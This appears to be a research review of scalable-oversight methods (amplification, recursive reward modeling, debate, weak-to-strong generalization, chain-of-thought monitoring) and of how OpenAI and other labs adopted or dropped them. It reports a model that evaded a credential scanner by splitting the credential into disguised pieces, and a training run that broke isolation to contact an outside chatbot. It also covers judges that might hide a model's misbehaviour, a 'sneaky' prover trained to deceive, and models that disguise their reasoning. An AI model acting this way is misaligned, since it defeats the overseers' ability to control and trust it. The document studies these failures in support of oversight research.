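DeepMind's document covers both 2018 proposals in one paragraph, under the heading "Other recursive AI assistance," and describes a difficulty with each. Amplification at first relies on people to combine the answers to subquestions, and recursive reward modeling requires someone to choose simpler problems for training the helper agents. The team planned to focus most on debate. It found debate's theoretical properties compelling, partly because researchers can study them before superhuman AI exists, and language models had made some experiments possible.

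The team has largely followed that plan. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that most of its effort on amplified oversight goes into experiments with versions of debate, and that it had not yet published these experiments. They describe the aim as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Neither of the other two proposals appears in their summary.

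One of the team's projects trains an agent on the overseer's approval of each step, without rewarding the step for what happens later. Recursive reward modeling, by contrast, trains agents on evaluations of outcomes. The project doesn't try to strengthen the overseer, but its training method removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps to work, even ones the overseer could not detect. The overseer can still approve a step because it expects the step to be useful later, so the agent can carry out long plans.

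So DeepMind has kept the purpose of the 2018 proposals and openly places its work in the same family. It chose to develop debate, one of the methods in that family.

### A test for the same idea

A shared purpose doesn't make two methods the same idea, because almost any attempt to supervise very capable AI has a similar purpose. The 2018 proposals described a particular loop with four features:

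1. A person, perhaps with AI assistance, supplies the judgment that the model learns from.
2. The assistant comes from the previous round of training.
3. The process repeats, with the improved model or a new one as the next assistant.
4. No external answer key decides what is correct.

The fourth feature separates amplification from the training of AlphaZero and similar programs. Christiano and colleagues made this distinction because those programs use an external reward function.

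Most of the early experiments lacked at least one of these features. The toy experiments of 2018 lacked the first because an algorithm stood in for the person. WebGPT and the critique experiment stopped after one level of assistance. OpenAI's book-summary project had all four, including the last, because a book has no single correct summary.

The second feature is the least clear-cut. Leike and colleagues were open to training all the agents together, so an assistant from the same round might also satisfy it. Debate uses assistants of this kind, since both debaters are copies of the model in training, but it has no series of assistants in which each helps to train the next.

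### AI feedback in place of human labels

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, is probably the best-known method that may continue these ideas. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer in light of a principle and rewrites the answer. People then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles. Its choices replace human choices in training the reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

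Like the 2018 proposals, this approach uses AI to evaluate AI when no correct answers are available for comparison. But human judgment enters mainly through the principles, and the model determines how they apply to each answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that people may struggle to tell whether the principles are right and whether the model has applied them correctly, and it presents debate as a way to check.

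Constitutional AI also lacks most of the recursion. The model criticizes answers from an earlier stage of its own training, but the published method runs its two stages only once. It doesn't produce a better critic to help people supervise a more capable model and then repeat the process with that model.

### Models that grade other models

What DeepMind calls bootstrapping matches the recursive step more closely. A lab uses its previous, already aligned generation of model as the judge when aligning a new one. This resembles the 2018 argument that each aligned agent could make it possible to train an aligned successor.

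That argument fails if the judge only appears to be aligned, because it might deliberately ignore bad behavior by the model it is judging. DeepMind's document suggests planting examples of bad behavior and checking that the judge reports them. To protect a misaligned model, the judge would have to stay silent nearly every time, because reporting the behavior even half the time would probably be enough for training to remove it. The test could still fail if the judge can tell planted examples from real ones.

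In this arrangement, an AI judge makes decisions that a person would make under recursive reward modeling. People can stay involved if the judge learns from AI-assisted human oversight, as DeepMind proposes for its cheaper reward models. If the assistants also came from the previous generation and the process repeated, the result would be very close to recursive reward modeling. The document presents these ideas as parts of a research plan and doesn't report training a model with the whole loop.

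Anthropic uses AI judges on its current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes a test in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms people. A third model then judges the exchange. Researchers use the results to decide what to change in training. To stop this kind of misbehavior, they made example responses, practice prompts, and artificial data for reward modeling. Leike reports that the rate of such misbehavior has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

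Claude now does most of the reading of these exchanges, but people still supervise the process and can understand the models' outputs. In this loose form of the 2018 loop, existing models help people find faults in new ones. In an online discussion, one writer called this kind of process evidence that iterated amplification works, since an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter one. An Anthropic researcher replied that this was the main hope, but that the company still relied extensively on direct human review to catch problems.

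### AI-assisted human review

Giving human reviewers an AI assistant is the practice that most clearly preserves the human overseer. One such assistant is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which points out bugs in code. At DeepMind, Jain and colleagues studied another, which helps reviewers check facts in answers from Google's Gemini.

The assistant breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Working alone, it judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly. The majority view of several unassisted human raters was correct for 80.6 percent. The raters did better than the assistant only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, by 71.3 percent to 60.5. Using human ratings for those sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

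Showing the raters the assistant's search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3 percent. Adding the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the assistant too much. After the raters had more practice, even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping, so a lab may have to keep changing the form of assistance.

The assistant is much like the first agent in recursive reward modeling. It learned fact-checking from human demonstrations, and a reward model trained on human preferences selected which of its outputs the raters saw. But Jain and colleagues used the assisted ratings to measure accuracy. They didn't train another model on them to serve as the next assistant, so the experiment covered only one level of the process.

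### Reasoning models as amplification

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Some writers think training such models may be a form of iterated amplification, because a model can produce better answers by reasoning at length and then train on those answers.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) begins the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. A search guided by the first network, M₀, finds better moves than M₀ does alone. Training on the search's results produces an improved network, M₁, and the cycle repeats.

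After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. It had learned to find good moves without the long search they had previously required.

Ord suggested doing the same with a language model. M₀ could be an ordinary model such as GPT-4o. Letting it reason at length would be the amplification step, and training M₁ to give the resulting answers without the long reasoning would be the distillation step. M₁ could then reason at length to train M₂. Ord offered this as a possible way to train future models but thought it was not at all clear that it would work. For example, progress might level off quickly, or each round might take too long.

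*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses an even broader definition. Amplification means using more resources to get better results from a model, such as letting it think longer or running many copies, and distillation means training a new model to get the same results with fewer resources. By this definition, early versions had already worked for years on math and coding problems with clear answers. In the scenario, by early 2027 models can judge less clear-cut work well enough for the method to improve them at many other tasks.

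Despite the resemblance, reasoning models usually learn from a different kind of signal. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* attributes the recent success of this training partly to math and code, which give unambiguous rewards. A program can compare a math answer with the correct one, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. The latest model produces each new round of attempts, but a program scores them against external answers or tests, and no human overseer judges them.

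In the 2018 permutation example, a checker with the correct answers would have caught X's mistake before it could spread. Answer-checked training is therefore reliable where a checker exists, but that is little evidence about tasks that nobody can check. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same distinction, treating amplified oversight as unnecessary when an algorithm can verify the behavior.

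Distillation doesn't fit perfectly either. R1's training ended with distillation into smaller models, but in Ord's loop the distilled model produces the next round of training data. This kind of training has also improved models mostly by helping them use longer reasoning well, and the gains for answers of a fixed length have been smaller. Ord's loop can continue only if the model's quick answers keep getting better.

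A more generous comparison could treat a language model's long reasoning as a simulated person working through a problem, since the model has learned from human writing how people think. Training on the conclusions might then resemble amplification even without an answer key. But H′, the stand-in for the person in the 2018 experiments, kept learning from new decisions by H. If a model trains only on its own conclusions, no one corrects how it splits up a problem.

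### How much depends on the definition

Applying the four features to each practice gives the following results.

| Practice | Human judgment in the loop | Assistant from the previous round | Process repeats | No external answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification experiments, 2018 | No, an algorithm stood in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Mainly through written principles | Partly, an earlier stage of the model | No | Yes |
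| Judges from the previous model generation | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, with each generation | Yes |
| AI-assisted fact-checking | Yes | Yes, for one level | No | Yes |
| Debate | Yes, if the judge is a person | No, copies of the current model | No series of assistants | Yes |
| Answer-checked reinforcement learning | No | Yes, the latest model | Yes | No |

The 2018 ideas are common practice at the leading labs if they are defined broadly, as any method in which AI helps produce the signal that trains better AI. Only the book summaries meet a strict definition, which requires all four features, and even they left out distillation and used a fixed algorithm to split the task. Jain and colleagues are stricter still and list both proposals among techniques "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks." Wu and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they described their project as a form of both.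 A lab could also have run the full loop without publishing it.

The definitions have been unclear from the start. In *New safety research agenda*, a 2018 forum discussion of recursive reward modeling, one reader asked whether it proposed anything new, because the announcement had called it an instance of iterated amplification. One of the paper's authors wrote at the time that the group had understood amplification quite differently. By 2020, five of the 11 proposals Hubinger compared were versions of amplification, and he listed recursive reward modeling separately. Another reader had objected that the name "iterated distillation and amplification" was too general, because it also described AlphaGo Zero and so left out what was new in Christiano's proposal.

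That objection applies to the broad definition too. Reasoning models show that repeatedly training AI on the results of long deliberation can make it more capable when something outside the loop checks the answers. Christiano and Leike wanted to know whether human judgment could stay reliable through many rounds of assistance without such a check. On the strict definition, the only public evidence is a 2021 project on summarizing books, in which errors accumulated.

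## Whether OpenAI's research changed before or after the 2024 departures

If OpenAI had already moved on from recursive reward modeling by May 2024, the departures that month can't be the whole reason it faded. To date the change, we can look at what OpenAI's alignment researchers published, when they must have done the work, and whether a person with AI assistance still supplied the training signal. These are better evidence than the method's name, because a lab can rename a method and keep using it.

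### Process supervision in mathematics

By the end of 2023, the three people who wrote the August 2022 plan had all co-written papers on other methods. Leike and Schulman co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), published on 31 May 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. It compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether a solution reached the right final answer, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. People marked each step of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

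The reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies those chances to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score. A ten-step solution whose steps each get 98 percent scores 82 percent, but if one of those steps gets 30 percent instead, the solution scores 25 percent.

For the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a reward model chose one solution per problem. The process-supervised reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome-supervised one. Taking the most common final answer, without a reward model, gave 69.6 percent. The two reward models had trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller, controlled comparisons. Process supervision also did better in these, which used a large reward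 model in place of the human labelers.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) later listed process supervision alongside both 2018 proposals as a way of breaking a problem into simpler parts. The grouping is reasonable, because process supervision lets a person check a long argument one short step at a time. Ought had tried the same thing with movie reviews, although the process supervision labelers could see the whole problem and every earlier step. But no AI assistant helped them judge the steps, and every problem had a known answer. Process supervision made ordinary human feedback more detailed without extending it to work people can't judge, so it is better seen as related to recursive reward modeling than as a replacement for it.

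### Weak-to-strong generalization

A clearer change came on 14 December 2023, when OpenAI's Superalignment team released its first paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, and presented it as a new research direction. Leike, Wu and Sutskever were co-authors.

Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment that captured what is hard about supervising superhuman AI and that they could run immediately. In their view, some earlier alignment research, including the 2018 papers on amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate, had addressed superhuman AI directly, but mostly with theory and toy problems. They thought other work, including OpenAI's own book-summary and critique projects, left out what is hard about superhuman models because it studied people supervising current ones.

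Their solution was to replace the human supervisor with a small model. The procedure for each task has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task.

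If W is the small model's accuracy, S is the student's and C is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers, the performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

In the earlier example, with accuracies of 60, 81 and 90 percent, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on the correct answers would score 1.

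Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student could outperform its supervisor because a large pretrained model has already learned a great deal about the task. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned something about whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and the student's answers may be more accurate than the labels. The student could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and the experiments measured how often each happened.

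The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The tasks came from 22 standard language benchmarks (on subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning), a set of chess puzzles, and OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward model.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Best method tried | Gap recovered with that method |
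|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | An extra term that rewards confidence | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size | Higher than with plain training |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without labels | About 10 to 20 points more |

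The confidence method gives the student some license to overrule its supervisor. Let f be the student's estimated probability that the answer to a question is yes, w the weak label, and f̂ the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. The student then minimizes

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as f moves away from its target, and α sets the weight of the student's own opinion. Suppose the student leans toward yes, the supervisor's label is no, and α is 0.75. The two terms together pull f toward 0.75, so the student keeps its answer. With α at zero, training would pull it all the way to no. The method helps if the student's leanings are more reliable than the labels. Where they aren't, it makes the student surer of its own mistakes.

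Bootstrapping is closer to the 2018 proposals. The small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This chain of supervision resembles recursive reward modeling, except that the intermediate models don't help a person judge anything.

Results were worst on reward modeling, where the student had to learn which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. OpenAI acknowledged that the confidence method still didn't work on this data. Alignment by reward modeling depends on learning such preferences, so if OpenAI was turning away from recursive reward modeling at the end of 2023, it can hardly have been because weak-to-strong training had proved better at this task. Burns and colleagues noted that their setup could be used to compare the two approaches, but they didn't make the comparison.

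"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists two ways in which its experiment might make the problem look easier than it is. Future models will probably know human behavior very well, so they may imitate human errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, so it already contained examples of the performance the experimenters hoped to draw out, but no such text will exist for abilities beyond the human level.

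The setup was faster to use because it required no human labelers and worked with any pair of models and any task that had correct answers, whereas a single round of recursive reward modeling requires a trained assistant and a group of people to use it. Leike's team changed direction for this practical reason while he was still at OpenAI.

### Leike's plan to use both

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023) called the new weak-to-strong method complementary to scalable oversight. He wrote that either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but in practice he expected to use both and work out the mix through engineering.

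He listed eight combinations, starting with recursive reward modeling. With help from AI assistants, people would compare a model's answers. Researchers would then train their most powerful model on those comparisons, using the best available weak-to-strong technique, to produce a reward model more reliable than the comparisons themselves. They would use that reward model to train the agent. The assistants would improve the human judgments, and generalization would make up for some of the remaining errors.

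In another combination, recursive reward modeling would serve only as a check. Researchers would train an agent with weak-to-strong methods, then use the same model to help people look for faults in the agent's behavior. Other combinations paired generalization with debate or with splitting tasks into pieces, or reserved generalization for tasks where judging is no easier than doing. Many of the combinations needed a strong reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods, and Leike noted that nobody on the team had yet studied how well such a model would hold up against an agent trained to maximize its score. The first combination relied on the least successful part of the paper, judging by the results on ChatGPT's preference data.

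He still had reservations about generalization. He wrote that using it on tasks nobody can evaluate requires "a leap of faith," and that he was personally not a fan. He thought a superhuman model would probably recognize when people were relying on faith, and that those would be natural moments for it to turn on them.

In the post, Leike also gave a rough estimate of what the plan would require. He measured the distance between models in orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, each a factor of ten. The aim was to align an automated alignment researcher somewhat better than people, and he thought this would take less than four orders of magnitude more compute than a human-level model. That might correspond to two or three steps of recursive reward modeling. He thought plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and that judging work being easier than doing it might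 cover at least one or two more. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two. He supported the estimate for judging with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, where the difference between what its contractors could write and what they could judge was worth two to three orders of magnitude. He called the figure of four an educated guess with large error bars.

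In December 2023, the lead author of recursive reward modeling, who also led OpenAI's Superalignment team, still planned to use the method and still described it in terms of recursive steps. OpenAI had left the method's name out of the Superalignment announcement five months earlier, but the omission did not mean that the team's leader had given up on it.

The budget also shows that the recursion had a smaller role than in 2018, because other methods would do part of the work of extending human judgment. Leike credited the idea of weak-to-strong generalization to Collin Burns and said he probably wouldn't have thought of it himself, though he soon saw that it was worth pursuing. So the plan changed because of a colleague's idea, while all three people who wrote the 2022 plan still worked at OpenAI.

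### CriticGPT and prover-verifier games

Two more papers on assisted evaluation appeared shortly after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Their author lists suggest that OpenAI did not continue this work under the new arrangements, although the publication dates alone would suggest that it did.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT in late June 2024. It was the direct successor to the 2022 critique experiment, applied to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as though they had found it in a review, so the researchers knew where the bugs were. Contractors also compared critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model based on GPT-4 to write critiques that the reward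 model scored highly. This was an advance on the 2022 method, since Saunders and colleagues had not used reinforcement learning on their critics.

On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. They also preferred reviews by people using CriticGPT to reviews by people working alone more than 60 percent of the time. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated flawless, even though most of those answers contained no code.

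The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. This matters a good deal for recursive reward modeling, because a false report can mislead a person who would otherwise have judged correctly. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports than it did. The experiment used fairly short code and, as in 2022, stopped at one level of assistance. OpenAI announced that it was beginning to use similar critics in RLHF labeling, which would have completed one round of the loop, with people using an AI assistant to produce the judgments that train the next model.

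Leike co-wrote "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" with five others and left OpenAI six weeks before it was published. The research involved hiring contractors to insert bugs, collecting their comparisons and training several critics, which takes much longer than six weeks. Nearly all of this work must have taken place while the Superalignment team existed, probably during the months when the team was short of computing power.

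The other paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), followed in mid-July. The researchers trained a model to produce work that is easier to judge, rather than giving the judge an assistant.

OpenAI researchers had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems made its solutions harder to follow. People checking heavily optimized solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with less optimized ones. To address this, the researchers trained a large model, called the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, called the verifier, to predict whether they were correct. The prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts when its role is "helpful," and for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts when its role is "sneaky." The verifier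 trains on both kinds of solutions, the provers train against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had served as judge during training. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The method needs an answer key to label solutions as correct or incorrect for the verifier. It could make reasoning more legible on problems with known answers, but extending that legibility to other problems would depend on generalization, much as weak-to-strong training does.

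Leike also co-authored this paper, as did Kirchner, who left OpenAI that summer or earlier. The two papers show that the Superalignment team hadn't given up on assisted evaluation before May 2024, since at least one group was building AI assistants for human judges until about the time the team broke up. Neither paper is evidence that OpenAI began new work on assisted evaluation after that month.

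The weak-to-strong paper was also published some time after the research began, so that change of direction came earlier than the paper's publication date. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the team already mentioned generalization as part of the plan, so the team had probably settled on the subject by then.

### OpenAI's later accounts of its approach

OpenAI's 2022 plan had three parts: training AI on human feedback, using AI to assist human evaluation, and building AI that does alignment research. The company's statements from 2025 and 2026 still include some of each part, but the role of assisted evaluation has changed the most.

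*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, still includes scalable oversight, under a heading it shares with active learning, verification and interfaces between people and AI. Neither iterated amplification nor recursive reward modeling appears. OpenAI described interfaces there that would let people audit and guide AI systems, and systems that notice when they are unsure and ask a person. Elsewhere, it described assisted evaluation as something it had already demonstrated, with AI-written critiques helping people notice flaws, for example when training a next-generation model with RLHF. OpenAI's most recent example of using intelligence to improve alignment was o1, which could apply its own reasoning to the task.

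One idea in the 2025 statement is quite close to recursive reward modeling. OpenAI was considering ways to keep a favorable balance between the strength of the training signal, such as a reward model, and the strength of the model being trained. Recursive reward modeling is one way to do that, since the overseer's assistants improve as the agents do. But OpenAI's overall plan had changed since 2022, when it relied on assisted evaluation to keep human feedback usable as models surpassed their raters. By 2025, assisted evaluation was one of many safeguards that OpenAI aimed to stack so that all of them would have to fail before anything went badly wrong.

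#### From the training signal to monitoring

By July 2026, AI was helping OpenAI's staff catch models misbehaving during their tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and looked for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. When a scanner blocked it from using a security credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. Nobody would have approved this sequence of steps, even though each step might have passed inspection individually.

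OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reads the model's whole course of action. If it detects that the model may be getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be low in severity.

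In this arrangement, an AI assistant points out a fault that a person would probably have missed, as in the 2018 proposal, and the work is too long for the person to read through. But the person's decision determines whether a session continues, and is not used as a reward to train the model. The connection with training is less direct. OpenAI turned the failures it found into new tests, and after noticing that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, trained it to remember them. Neither amplification nor recursive reward modeling appears in the post.

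The fullest account of the new approach is *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). It describes two main kinds of alignment training in use. In one, a model earns reward when its actions agree with a written specification or a model of people's preferences, and the evaluator is usually another AI system. In the other, researchers try to get good behavior from what a model has learned in pretraining, for instance by writing suitable training texts. Pachocki didn't mention either 2018 proposal, or people using AI assistance to supply the training signal.

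Pachocki thought both kinds of training had serious weaknesses. The first can be brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered, and intensive training on difficult goals can undo the second. Because there was no good theory of how models generalize, he thought the ability to check whether alignment training had worked was arguably more important than the training itself. OpenAI's "primary bet" for this was chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

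The bet relies on leaving that reasoning alone. OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. This is nearly the reverse of process supervision, which rewards individual steps. OpenAI had recommended process supervision in May 2023, partly because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. By Pachocki's argument, a model rewarded for endorsed reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text less useful as evidence. OpenAI thus came to avoid a method from the same family as the 2018 proposals when training the reasoning it wanted to monitor.

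He also reported that the bet was getting weaker. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out. He hoped to combine this kind of monitoring with tools for directly inspecting a model's internal activity.

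The third part of the 2022 plan survives almost intact. Pachocki listed among OpenAI's priorities an automated AI researcher that would work with people on the alignment problem. In 2022 OpenAI planned for people to supervise such a system through assisted evaluation, but in 2026 it relies largely on monitoring instead. Three weeks after the essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk.

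#### The October and November documents

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's public Model Spec is weaker evidence about training methods, since it mainly describes how models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organized that behavior around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI was exploring new training methods to teach these values and would publish results later. The article's summary doesn't describe the new methods or mention either of the 2018 proposals.

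The Spec also has a new section on oversight, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It requires the model to support oversight and correction, make its actions legible, and report signs that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised its oversight. A model that did all this would be much easier to oversee, but a badly misaligned model is the least likely to comply. For that reason, the overseer in the 2018 proposals had help from assistants trained separately for the purpose, or at least rewarded for finding faults.

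OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divided a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with different safeguards for each. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of protection: alignment, isolation from other systems, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depended on isolation and monitoring at that stage. One reason it gave was that training involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

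People still review what the monitors find. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after the alert. After a model's public release, AI agents and human reviewers together look for misuse and for misbehavior by the model. The summary does not describe using assisted human judgments as a training signal, and it does not mention amplification or recursive reward modeling.

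### What the dates imply

OpenAI's silence about a method is not good evidence that its researchers have stopped using it. The July 2023 announcement omitted recursive reward modeling while Leike was still planning around it. The later documents are mostly broad statements for the public, and OpenAI publishes more technical work elsewhere, including on its *Alignment Research Blog*. Pachocki also did not explain how OpenAI trains the AI systems that grade its models. If those graders learn partly from the judgments of people with AI assistants, OpenAI could be using a version of recursive reward modeling without calling it that.

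The public record shows that OpenAI's priorities changed at least five months before the departures of May 2024, under the same leaders, so the departures didn't cause the change. In August 2022 OpenAI called recursive reward modeling the basis of its main direction in assisted evaluation. By December 2023 it was one of several methods Leike hoped to combine, and the Superalignment team's first paper had introduced a different one.

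The 2024 departures better explain what happened to assisted evaluation afterwards. The team was still working on critics for human judges in its last months, and the research had produced encouraging results and a plan to use them in training. Less than a year later, OpenAI described those results as a past demonstration. The loss of Leike, Schulman, Wu and several of their co-authors is an obvious possible reason this work did not remain a prominent part of OpenAI's plans.

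OpenAI's work on reasoning models also seems to have begun before the departures. Pachocki dates its first convincing results to mid-2023, about when the company announced Superalignment. He writes that he and his colleagues saw the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring while developing those models. This is his recollection three years later, but OpenAI did hide the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview in September 2024, partly, by his account, to shield it from pressure to make it presentable. If he is right, chain-of-thought monitoring, which is now the central approach, was already taking shape inside OpenAI while Leike's team was there. It would probably have competed with assisted evaluation for attention even if nobody had left.

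## Whether experiments show that assisted oversight works

OpenAI's changes of plan are poor evidence about whether the 2018 proposals would succeed, because a company can drop a method that works or keep one that doesn't. Both proposals rest on three assumptions that researchers can test. The first is that AI assistance improves the overseer's judgment. The second is that judging work is easier than doing it, even when the work is itself a judgment. The third is that these advantages last as each newly trained model helps oversee a stronger one.

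### Whether assistance improves judgment

In 2022 no AI system was broadly better than people, which made it hard to test how people would oversee one. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the result at the end.

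The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, many in specialized subjects. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with an AI assistant.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
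| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

People who copied the assistant would have scored no higher than it did, so the participants' lead of about ten points suggests they caught some of its mistakes. One useful trick was to ask about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, in a new conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

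The test was small and fairly easy on the participants. Bowman and colleagues left out two of the ten because they did better alone than the assistant did. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not have. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99 percent, only 81 percent of the assisted answers were right.

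#### Debate with human judges

Many later experiments tested debate, usually by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, so if debate does better, the opposing speaker is probably helping.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe a mixed record in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about QuALITY stories did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. But in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right quotation. The 2018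 proposals also have to work when the overseer can see everything and still can't tell whether the work is good.

Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people, asking about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. In the basic version, each participant in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51 to 49 percent.

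The gain is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it only brought the debate group up to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the researchers assigned the consultant false statements to defend as often as true ones.

Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Having participants discuss the debate with one another before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

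#### Debate with AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made consultancy a fairer comparison by letting the model argue for its own answer to a programming or logic problem. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution, said whether it agreed, and gave reasons. A weaker model that could see the whole problem and solution then judged whether the solution was correct.

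The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

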